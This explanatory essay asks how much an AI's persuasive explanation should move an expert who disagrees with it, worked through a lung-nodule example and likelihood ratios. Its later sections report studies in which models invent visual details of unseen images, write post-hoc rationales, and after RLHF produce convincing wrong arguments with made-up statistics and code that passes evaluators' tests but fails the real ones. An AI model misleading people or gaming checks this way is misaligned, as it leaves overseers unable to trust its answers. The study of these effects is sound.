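# How much a persuasive explanation tells experts when an AI disagrees with them

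## What an AI's explanation can be evidence of

AI systems that answer questions in medicine, science or programming often give reasons for their answers. These reasons matter most when the system reaches a divergent conclusion, meaning an answer that differs from the one the relevant experts hold. The experts then have to work out whether the system has found something they missed or has made a mistake, and its explanation (the reasons it states for its conclusion) is often the only new information they have. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis.

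Suppose a radiologist is looking at a chest CT scan that shows a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, 14 millimetres across. She attributes it to an old infection and reports it as benign. An AI system working from the same scan classifies the nodule as malignant and gives three reasons: its edge is irregular, it has grown from 11 to 14 millimetres in a year, and it is in the upper lobe. A biopsy, removing some of the tissue for examination, would settle the question. But biopsies carry risks, so she has to decide whether the AI's reasons justify ordering one.

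The example is close to current practice. Radiologists were asked, for *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that interprets CT scans and drafts the written report, to rate the statement that they would re-examine the scan if the AI disagreed with them. Doctors also use the three reasons in the example. Mosmann, Borba and colleagues (2016), in *Solitary pulmonary nodule and 18F-FDG PET/CT. Part 1*, discuss all of them as signs that help to separate cancer from harmless nodules. They note that a 26% increase in diameter doubles a nodule's volume, so growth from 11 to 14 millimetres is a serious finding that a busy reader could put down to measurement error.

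### The patient and the model

The reasons might give the radiologist evidence about the patient or about how the system works, and it is easy to confuse the two. If the edge of the nodule really is irregular, that is evidence about the patient, however the system used it. If the system relied on the edge, that is a fact about the system, even if the edge is actually smooth.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. It separates the true rule linking scans to diagnoses, the rule the model follows, and the model's errors, where the two rules give different answers. The radiologist wants to know whether she is looking at an error. The paper's main result is that, without assumptions about what she already knows about the task, an explanation can improve her understanding of the model's rule but not of the right diagnosis or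 of when the model is wrong. For example, learning that the system gave weight to the irregular edge helps her with the patient only because she already knows that irregular edges are associated with cancer.

Chen and colleagues also ran studies with human participants. Those who could not draw on relevant intuitions were more likely to agree with the model's answer, and participants in general agreed more often when the explanation fitted their intuitions. Chen and colleagues say that these experiments do not directly prove the theorems, but the result explains why an expert can learn something from an explanation that a layperson cannot, and why she may be quickest to accept one that confirms what she already believes.

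An explanation can help by connecting familiar findings. In the reader study for *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), one radiologist reported rethinking a conclusion after the AI connected an enlarged heart with diffuse opacity in the lungs and suggested heart failure. Presumably any radiologist knows what heart failure looks like on a film, and the AI added the connection. This is one reader's report, and rethinking a conclusion doesn't necessarily improve it.

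### Persuasive, sound and faithful

People praise explanations in several ways at once, and it pays to keep the kinds of praise apart.

An explanation is persuasive if it is likely to move the reader towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. It is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion. It is faithful if it contains the considerations that produced the model's conclusion.

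Research on language systems has long distinguished persuasive explanations from faithful ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to humans, and criticize many authors for conflating it with faithfulness. They worry most about a judge who uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, finds its explanation convincing, and wrongly assumes it describes how the program reached its prediction.

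Logicians use "sound" more strictly than this report does. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a sound argument has true premises and a form that guarantees the conclusion, so its conclusion is always true. Diagnostic reasons are inductive, in the vocabulary of Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, which means they provide some grounds for the conclusion but don't guarantee it. An explanation that is sound in this looser sense can therefore have a false conclusion. For example, the radiologist's nodule might have an irregular edge and real growth but turn out to be organizing pneumonia, which Mosmann and colleagues list among the benign conditions that occasionally produce irregular edges. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion.

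Each property can occur without the others, as three versions of the example show.

- Persuasive only. The system writes a fluent paragraph about the irregular edge and the growth. In fact the edge is smooth, the nodule measured 14 millimetres a year ago as well, and what tipped the system towards "malignant" was a technician's marker in the corner of the image.
- Sound only. The edge, the growth and the location are all as the system describes them, but it buries them in a page of measurements that the radiologist skims past. The marker still produced the answer.
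- Faithful only. The system reports that it answered "malignant" because of the marker. This is an accurate account of a worthless reason, and it leaves her unmoved.

Experiments suggest that AI models can write persuasive explanations of images they haven't seen. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images without giving them the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini-3-Pro reported illnesses far more often than normal findings. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Using cues in the wording, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions, and some of its explanations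 were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

So a system can give a correct answer and a convincing visual argument for it without ever having received the image. The experiment shows that vivid detail about a nodule's edge is weak evidence that the system got that detail from the scan. It does not show that models ignore the scans they receive.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text to "explain" its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers, but a user would do better with them because the sensible-looking ones come with the correct answers. Unfaithful reasons can therefore be good evidence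 about the patient if they tend to be better when the AI is right.

The radiologist also cannot easily judge whether an explanation is faithful. She can check its description of the nodule's edge against the scan, but reading the explanation more carefully will not tell her whether the edge drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation measures only how plausible it is. Researchers have to test faithfulness by other means. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) reports one such test, which found that some explanations on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

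### How much an explanation should move the expert

The standard tool for measuring evidence is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule that makes it useful, which works on odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

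odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the claim is that the AI is right, and the evidence is that it gave this particular explanation. Suppose the radiologist has heard the AI's verdict, "malignant", but has not read its reasons, and thinks there is a 30% chance it is right. Her odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If the AI is three times as likely to give such an explanation when it is right as when it is wrong, the ratio is 3 and her odds rise to 1.29, a probability of 56%. If the ratio is 1.2, her odds rise to 0.51, a probability of 34%. If the ratio is 1, she should stay at 30%, however well the explanation reads.

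The table adds a few values, with the rough grading that *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* reports for medical tests.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that the AI is right, starting from 30% | Medical grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% | minimal decrease |
| 1 | 30% | no change |
| 1.2 | 34% | minimal increase |
| 3 | 56% | small increase |
| 8 | 77% | moderate increase |
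| 20 | 90% | large increase |

From here on, "weak evidence" means evidence with a ratio close to 1. *Clinical classification in low back pain*, which compiles diagnostic rules, counts a finding as useful for ruling a disorder in only if its ratio is above 2, so weak evidence would not qualify. The ratio can also be below 1. If the AI cites an irregular edge and the radiologist can see plainly that the edge is smooth, the explanation should lower her confidence in the verdict.

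An explanation's persuasiveness is how far it moves her estimate, which may be more or less than the ratio justifies. Suppose she reads the three reasons and her estimate rises from 30% to 80%. Only a ratio above 9 would justify that. If the true ratio was 1.2, the explanation has misled her by a wide margin, even if the nodule turns out to be malignant.

A reason can also sound much weightier than it is. Mosmann and colleagues report that about 70% of malignant lung tumours sit in the upper lobes, but this location adds little to the AI's case because plenty of benign nodules sit there as well. The paper lists a likelihood ratio of only 1.22 for an upper- or middle-lobe location, compared with 5.54 for an irregular edge and 3.40 for growth at a rate like this one. The figure for an irregular edge may be too high. *Incidence and risk factors for malignancy*, a meta-analysis from 2026, reports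 an odds ratio of 2.22 for irregular or ill-defined margins, and odds ratios usually come out higher than likelihood ratios.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 23, which overstates how strongly the explanation supports the AI's answer. The numbers apply to findings that are really there, but the radiologist has only the system's statement that they are there, and the system might have written the same statement about a benign nodule. She has also looked at the scan herself, so her 30% already reflects whatever she made of the edge. The explanation can add only what she had not taken in, which in this case may be the growth. How far the ratio falls when a system's reasons are selected to support its answer is a separate dispute.

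### Where the reasons come from

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. The steps a model writes on the way to an answer are called its chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), writing out these steps makes models more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language, and on some tasks a model cannot reach the answer without them. Reasons given in a chain of thought could therefore have shaped the answer.

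A model can also give its answer and justify it in the same reply. If it writes "malignant" first, the sentences that follow cannot have helped to produce that answer.

When someone asks an AI for its reasons after it has answered, the explanation may be a post-hoc rationale, meaning reasons composed for an answer that was already settled. *CheXPO* (2025), a method for training chest X-ray models, gives a clear example. Its prompt gives a model a question, the answer and the written findings, and asks for an explanation that simulates a professional radiologist evaluating the image directly. It also tells the model to avoid words such as "reported" and "mentioned", which would reveal that the findings came from a document. The resulting explanation could well be sound, since the findings may be accurate, but it cannot be a faithful account of how anyone reached the answer.

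Developers then shape how all this text reads. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate the ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. Raters can mistake what looks correct for what is correct, because they are often short of time and tend to approve answers that are assertive or long. An explanation that persuades a hurried rater to approve a wrong answer earns as much reward as one that supports a right answer.

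It is less certain than this reasoning suggests that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Wen and colleagues reported that people accepted wrong answers more often after a model had RLHF training, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the set-up unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their post, they add that they do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The argument about incentives therefore still stands, but Wen and colleagues' results should carry little weight.

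RLHF is also only one stage of training now. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it alongside newer training that rewards a model for correct answers in domains where answers can be checked. When a developer rewards only the checked answer, the reward does not favour reasons that please a reader.

### Four views, and what divides them

There are four main views of what the radiologist should do with the AI's three reasons. She could judge the argument on its merits, on the ground that an expert should be able to tell a good case for malignancy from a bad one. She could discount it, because a system that can write a good case for either diagnosis would have produced one whether or not it was right. She could set the argument aside and ask how often the system has been right in past disagreements with radiologists, which would replace her guess of 30%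 with a measured figure. Or she could treat the explanation as a list of claims and check them, starting with those she can test with a ruler and last year's scan.

Experiments can test some of the points on which these views conflict. If AI arguments are more persuasive when the position argued for is true, experts can learn something by judging them, and if they are equally persuasive either way, there is a strong case for discounting them. It also matters whether a specialist's training protects her against explanations that are wrong but convincing, and whether the reasons in a model's explanation are the ones that produced its answer. Reading a second system's argument for "benign" might help her, or it might only leave her with two good arguments to choose between. Some expert disputes have no equivalent of a biopsy, an independent way to establish which answer is correct. Without one,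 nobody can compile the track record needed to settle how far to trust the AI.

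## The case for judging the argument on its merits

The simplest advice to the radiologist is to read the AI's reasons and judge whether they are good. If the nodule has grown from 11 to 14 millimetres, that growth is evidence of cancer whether a colleague, a student or a machine points it out. She can follow the argument without trusting the system or knowing how it works.

On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation is faithful. An irregular edge that the doctor had missed is a reason to consider a biopsy, even if the AI reached its verdict because of the technician's marker.

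### Reasons and the people who hold them

Philosophers call two people peers when they have the same evidence and are about equally good at weighing it. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, defended what became known as the right reasons view of how peers should respond when they reach opposite conclusions. On this view, what each person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. Whoever weighed it correctly may keep her belief, and the disagreement alone gives her no reason to change it. Kelly notes that people don't ordinarily count their own belief as further evidence for itself. A doctor who has formed an opinion from a scan does not add "and I believe it" to the list of findings, and Kelly doubts that a second doctor's opinion, formed from the same scan, belongs on the list either.

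The rival position is the equal weight view, on which peers should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this lets people reach reasonable opinions through bad reasoning. Suppose two radiologists study a scan that supports a 20% chance of cancer. One says 20% and the other, reasoning badly, says 80%. If they split the difference, as the view requires, both end up at 50%, and the careless radiologist's new figure counts as reasonable just because she met someone who disagreed with her. Kelly had by then softened his own position to what he calls the Total Evidence View, on which both the other person's opinion and the original evidence count.

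But a careless reader may feel just as sure as a careful one. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* points out that if both parties follow Kelly, each should conclude that the other has reasoned badly, and nobody can tell which of them is rational without first settling who is right. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues that even someone who has weighed the evidence correctly should give a peer's view equal weight.

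This is a serious problem for people who know only each other's conclusions. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Disagreement and alienation*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić calls the usual framing a distortion because it leaves out what the disagreement is about and why each person holds their view. But the radiologist has the AI's reasons. If she measures last year's scan and gets 11 millimetres, she learns something about the nodule without having to decide who is the better reader. She can still weigh that evidence wrongly, and the right reasons view gives her no way to tell when she has.

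### What an expert can assess and a novice cannot

How much she can learn this way depends on what she already knows. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in accepting its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener can assess neither the premises nor how well they support the conclusion, but infers from how well one expert argues that this expert probably knows more than the other. For example, one expert might have a rebuttal for everything the other offers, while the other has none.

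Goldman thinks laypeople will struggle to get direct justification, because much of an expert's argument consists of "esoteric" statements, whose truth they can't determine. A novice usually lacks some or all of the premises, is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and is unaware of many of the facts that would undercut the argument (its "defeaters"). The radiologist is much better off on all three counts. She knows, for example, that irregular edges are associated with cancer, a statement that is esoteric for her patient.

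Indirect justification is weak when the arguer is a language model. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but a weak one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. A language model produces quick, smooth text on almost any subject, including, as Asadi and colleagues found, images it has never received. So the case for judging an AI's argument on its merits has to rest on direct justification.

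Experts already judge each other partly by their own knowledge of the subject. Goldman describes what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration, in which a scientist uses her own opinions about a subject to evaluate another scientist's authority. This needs care when the AI disagrees with the radiologist, because her opinion of the nodule is what is in dispute. If she marks the system down for disagreeing with her, she can never learn from it. She can still use her opinions that are not in dispute, such as what an irregular edge looks like and what it tends to mean.

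Experts cannot judge an argument on its merits when its premises are new. If the AI's explanation cites a texture inside the nodule that no textbook describes, the radiologist can understand the claim but, like a novice, cannot assess it. Judging on the merits therefore works best when the AI has reached an unexpected conclusion from familiar premises.

### The three reasons for malignancy

The radiologist can first check whether the cited findings are on the scan. She can enlarge the nodule to look at its edge, measure it on both scans, and see at a glance which lobe it is in. The edge is the hardest to judge, because careful readers may differ on how ragged it must be to count as irregular.

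Next she has to check whether the field accepts the rules that connect these findings to cancer. It does, although the upper-lobe rule is weak. Then she has to decide whether the conclusion follows. "Malignant" is too strong, because the three findings at most make cancer likely enough to justify a biopsy. She could reasonably accept every reason, reject the verdict as worded, and still order the biopsy.

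She cannot tell from the argument alone what the system left out. Perhaps the nodule contains fat, which points to a harmless growth. Perhaps the patient had pneumonia in that part of the lung six weeks before the scan, or last year's scan was too coarse for the 11-millimetre figure to be reliable. Every sentence in the explanation could be true, and the conclusion could still be a poor one given all the facts about the patient.

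Her training fills part of this gap, because she knows what usually weakens a case for cancer and will look for fat without being told to. But training can't give her a scan held by another hospital, or an alternative that doesn't occur to her. She can examine the claims in the explanation, though she has to think of the omissions herself.

### Evaluating other people's arguments

Having the right knowledge is not enough if people apply it carelessly to arguments, but Mercier and Sperber give some reason for optimism. *Why do humans reason?* proposes that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade, which suits a species that depends heavily on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. On this theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but more objective and demanding when they evaluate the arguments of others. That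 would suit the radiologist, since the AI has produced the argument and she only has to evaluate it.

Critics of the theory reply that people without specific training are generally poor at both evaluating and producing arguments. The radiologist is trained in radiology, not argument, although the two overlap a good deal here. She isn't a neutral judge either, because she has already reported the nodule as benign and is probably thinking of reasons to defend her report while she evaluates the AI's argument. Being demanding would protect her from a bad argument for malignancy, but it might also lead her to dismiss a good one and leave the patient's cancer untreated.

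### The feeling of understanding

When an argument convinces the radiologist, she feels that the findings fit together. The main objection to judging arguments on their merits is that this feeling is a poor guide to whether she has understood anything.

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding drives people to accept explanations, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good one. He supposes that Galen, the ancient physician, found it gratifying to trace melancholy, wrongly, to black bile. Darwin, who was right, also called his explanation satisfactory.

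Trout attributes the feeling in part to two biases, one of which is overconfidence. He cites an experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people about the most frequent cause of death and had them state the odds that their answer was correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99% certainty, they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or higher, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

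The other is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered their forecasts as better than they had been, and after three to six months 84% of them showed the bias. Similarly, the radiologist might read "malignant", look back at the edge, and feel that she had half noticed it all along. The bias is probably weaker for her, at least until the explanation begins to persuade her, because she doubts the AI's verdict, while Fischhoff and Beyth's participants believed they knew what had happened.

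Trout also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes on plane crashes. Investigators who read the cockpit transcripts find factors that seem to explain the crash, such as tired crews, bad weather and garbled communication. But these factors are common, so they would not have predicted it very well. The upper-lobe location is likewise a common factor that seems to explain an outcome but does not predict it very well.

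People may also use the feeling to decide when to stop thinking. Trout suggests this in passing, and it is the central argument of Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). People have limited time and need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal, so anyone who can imitate it can get people to stop before they find the flaws. The imitator also has an advantage over an honest explainer, because he can make his account as clear as possible without keeping it accurate.

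One of Nguyen's two main examples is numerical scoring. Large institutions adopt it for good administrative reasons, and it then takes over people's judgement because it is so easy to use. An AI that learned from human approval to write clear explanations could have the same effect without anyone at the developer meaning to mislead. Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, similarly argues that experiences of clarity can do epistemic damage and may in some cases compel belief.

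If Nguyen is right, the feeling of clarity does the most harm where judging on the merits is already weakest, in spotting what an explanation leaves out. A clear paragraph about edge and growth makes the radiologist feel that she has finished when she still has to think of pneumonia herself.

Nguyen also reports Reber and Unkelbach's finding that ease of understanding is a useful guide to truth when a person meets more true statements than false ones. Most of the AI's verdicts may well be true, since the radiologist presumably agrees with most of them. But when the AI disagrees with her, she gives it only a 30% chance of being right, so she should expect most of those verdicts to be false and put less trust in how easily the explanation reads.

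### The reply from training

Defenders of judging on the merits can answer that experts are harder to satisfy. A layperson who reads that the nodule is ragged and growing finds the explanation complete because they know of no other, but a radiologist questions it because she knows several harmless conditions that look like this.

Trout's own paper gives this reply some support. He holds that people are systematically correct about their own accuracy only when they have a good theory of the process they are judging, and radiologists do have tested rules about nodules. He also mentions a study by Arkes, Christensen and colleagues (1987) in which persistent, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, though he doubts that scientists get anything like it in their ordinary work. Radiologists get some feedback, because biopsies reveal some of their errors, but a radiologist who wrongly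 reports a nodule as benign may not hear about it for years, if at all.

However, Trout does not think training solves the problem. He cites research in which physicists, economists and demographers were overconfident even about the content of their own fields. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is. A radiologist may well expect more of an explanation than her patient does and still accept one too easily.

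Nguyen recommends making a habit of being suspicious of ideas that are effortless and seem to explain everything, just as people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that are a little too delicious. The radiologist could treat an unusually tidy explanation as a reason to look at the scan for longer. This would do little harm as long as she doesn't also mark the AI down for being clear, since correct explanations are often clear too.

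### What the view predicts

If experts can judge AI arguments on their merits, they should follow good explanations of right answers and reject explanations of wrong ones. Researchers call this pattern appropriate reliance. They measure how often people adopt the AI's advice when it is right and, separately, how often they resist it when it is wrong.

Suppose the radiologist and the AI disagree about 100 nodules, and the AI is right about 30 of them. Its explanations convince her in 24 of those 30 cases (80%) and in 14 of the 70 cases where it is wrong (20%). She is four times as likely to be convinced when the AI is right (a likelihood ratio of 4). The AI is right in 24 of the 38 cases where she is convinced, or 63%.

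If the explanations convince her in 56 of the 70 wrong cases instead of 14, the ratio falls to 1. The AI is then right in 24 of the 80 cases in which she is convinced. That is the same 30% she started with, so being convinced is no evidence that the AI is right. She accepts just as many right answers as before, so the problem wouldn't show up in a study that recorded only those.

The view also implies that experts who see the AI's reasons should do better than experts who see only its verdict, and that specialists should tell good explanations from bad ones more reliably than lay readers do. Trials with physicians and experiments on lay readers bear on these predictions. If physicians accepted wrong diagnoses about as readily as right ones when both came with persuasive explanations, it would not help to reply that reasons are public, because the physicians would have seen the reasons and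 still been unable to tell which diagnoses to believe.

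## The case that an argument chosen to convince proves little

If an AI can write a good case for either diagnosis, the radiologist learns little from its good case for one of them, so she has reason to discount its explanation. Being an excellent judge of arguments doesn't solve this. Someone who goes through many arguments and shows her only the one that meets her standards can mislead her even when she judges that argument correctly.

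### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, set out the idea in two short essays. In the first, *The Bottom Line* (2007), two sealed boxes are up for auction and one of them contains a diamond. Some signs help show which one it is; for example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a blank sheet, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A.

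Yudkowsky argues that the bottom line depended only on who bid more, and that nothing the arguer later wrote above it could make it more likely to be true. He contrasts this with a curious inquirer who first lists all the signs on both boxes and then works out that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Her figure is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led her to a different figure.

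A post-hoc rationale resembles a case written by someone who chose the conclusion first. If the AI had already classified a lesion as malignant before it began to write, the quality of its explanation mostly shows how good the system is at writing explanations.

The verdict itself can still be evidence. Yudkowsky allows that owners with better boxes may be keener to hire an arguer, and *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to his essay, considers the quality of the process that picked the conclusion. The AI presumably reached "malignant" by analyzing a scan rather than by taking the highest bid. But the radiologist settled on 30% after hearing the verdict, so her estimate already accounts for it. On the discounting view, the AI's three reasons should hardly change that estimate.

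The second essay, Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), is about an arguer who says only true things. It uses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report.

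- The speaker picked those three tosses before throwing the coin. Each head doubles the odds, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the chance is 89%.
- The speaker always reports every head. The other seven tosses were therefore tails, the ratio is 1/16, and the chance is 6%.
- The speaker wants you to believe that the coin favours heads, and names three heads whenever there are three to name. A coin that favours heads almost always produces at least three in ten tosses, but a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. The ratio is 1.4 and the chance is 59%.

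All three speakers say the same true sentence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* argues that the listener should respond both to the sentence and to the fact that this speaker, following this rule, said it. Likewise, everything an AI writes about a nodule could be accurate, and its explanation could still be like the third speaker's report, because a nodule has many features and a few of them will usually point towards cancer.

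Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which the blogger Scott Alexander first posted in 2013, describes what this is like for the reader. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky and whose theories contradicted each other. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should ignore good arguments on the subject. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he says, convincingness is no evidence either way, which in the terms used here means its likelihood ratio is 1.

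Alexander limits this policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The radiologist is reading about nodules, which she knows very well, so his conclusion applies to her only if an AI can produce explanations that satisfy an expert even when its answer is wrong.

### The best of several drafts

A simple model shows how quickly selection can make a satisfying explanation worthless as evidence. Suppose the AI has settled on "malignant" and drafts an explanation. The draft has a 60% chance of satisfying the radiologist if the nodule is malignant and a 20% chance if it is benign. A satisfying draft then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and it should raise her estimate of the probability of malignancy from 30% to 56%.

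Now suppose the AI writes several drafts and shows her the best one. She will be satisfied unless every draft fails. If the nodule is malignant, each draft fails with probability 0.4, so all n drafts fail with probability 0.4ⁿ. If it is benign, they all fail with probability 0.8ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a satisfying explanation is therefore

(1 − 0.4ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

and the ratio when even the best draft fails to satisfy her is 0.4ⁿ / 0.8ⁿ, or 0.5ⁿ.

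| Drafts | Satisfied if malignant | Satisfied if benign | Ratio if satisfied | Her estimate, from 30% | Ratio if not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.33 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 1.47 | 39% | 0.03 |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 1.12 | 32% | 0.001 |
| 20 | over 99% | 99% | 1.01 | 30% | 0.000001 |

The radiologist's judgement is equally good in every row, and only the number of chances the AI has to satisfy her changes. With 20 drafts, it nearly always finds one she likes, whether or not the patient has cancer.

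The last column shows the reverse effect. If the AI has tried five times and its best explanation still doesn't satisfy her, the ratio is 0.03 and her estimate should fall from 30% to about 1%, because a strong writer with five attempts would almost certainly have found a satisfying case for a real cancer. So when she knows that the AI has searched hard for a good argument, she learns much more from a poor explanation than from a good one. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, on Gwern.net, reaches a similar result with a different model. It treats arguments as data points that someone has censored before passing them on, and shows that weak evidence for a belief can then be a good reason to move away from it.

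The expert can use this effect only if she sees the AI's failures. A product that hides low-scoring explanations, or keeps drafting until one scores well, removes the most informative cases. She also has to know that the system searched thoroughly for a good explanation, since a poor explanation from a single draft has a ratio of only 0.5.

The model also assumes that the drafts are independent, meaning that, given whether the nodule is malignant, one draft's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails. Drafts from the same system about the same scan are unlikely to be independent. If they were near copies, 20 drafts would be little different from one, and the ratio would stay close to 3.

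The facts of the case also limit how often drafting can produce a satisfying explanation. Suppose that in 60% of benign cases nothing the AI could write would satisfy the radiologist, perhaps because she can plainly see fat in the nodule, and that in the other 40% each draft has a 50% chance of satisfying her. A single draft still satisfies her 20% of the time, as before. But however many drafts the AI writes, it can't satisfy her in more than 40% of benign cases, and the ratio never falls below 2.5. A satisfying explanation therefore remains useful evidence even when the AI has chosen it from many drafts.

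The reverse effect is also easily weakened. Suppose one cancer in ten looks so harmless on the scan that no draft could make a good case for malignancy, and each draft has a two-thirds chance of making a good case for any of the others. Five failed drafts then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, and her estimate falls to 12% instead of 1%.

How much to discount an explanation therefore depends on how many false conclusions an AI can defend convincingly to an expert. Experiments that compare how well AI arguments persuade people of true and false claims provide direct evidence on this.

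### Training as the selector

RLHF can do the selecting in advance by making the kinds of reply that people approve of more common, so an AI doesn't have to write 20 drafts for each patient. A single reply from the trained model may be like the best of many from the untrained one.

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment was an early attempt to measure this with real readers. Its design is instructive despite the bugs Chandna and colleagues found.

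Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model (the "general" reward) was trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies on many subjects, and the other on people's judgements of arguments on this task. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

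Then they had people judge the outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task they hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

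| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about how reward changes a model's behaviour, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward.

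The approval rates for wrong answers also put a ceiling on how much an evaluator's approval could be worth. Even if evaluators had approved every correct answer from the model trained on the general reward, they approved 70.2% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of their approval could be no higher than 1.42. Before training the ceiling was 2.14. (Wen and colleagues counted these approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

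The evaluators were no lazier after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. The difference was in the material they judged. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more believable. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and tended to pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed every such test but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

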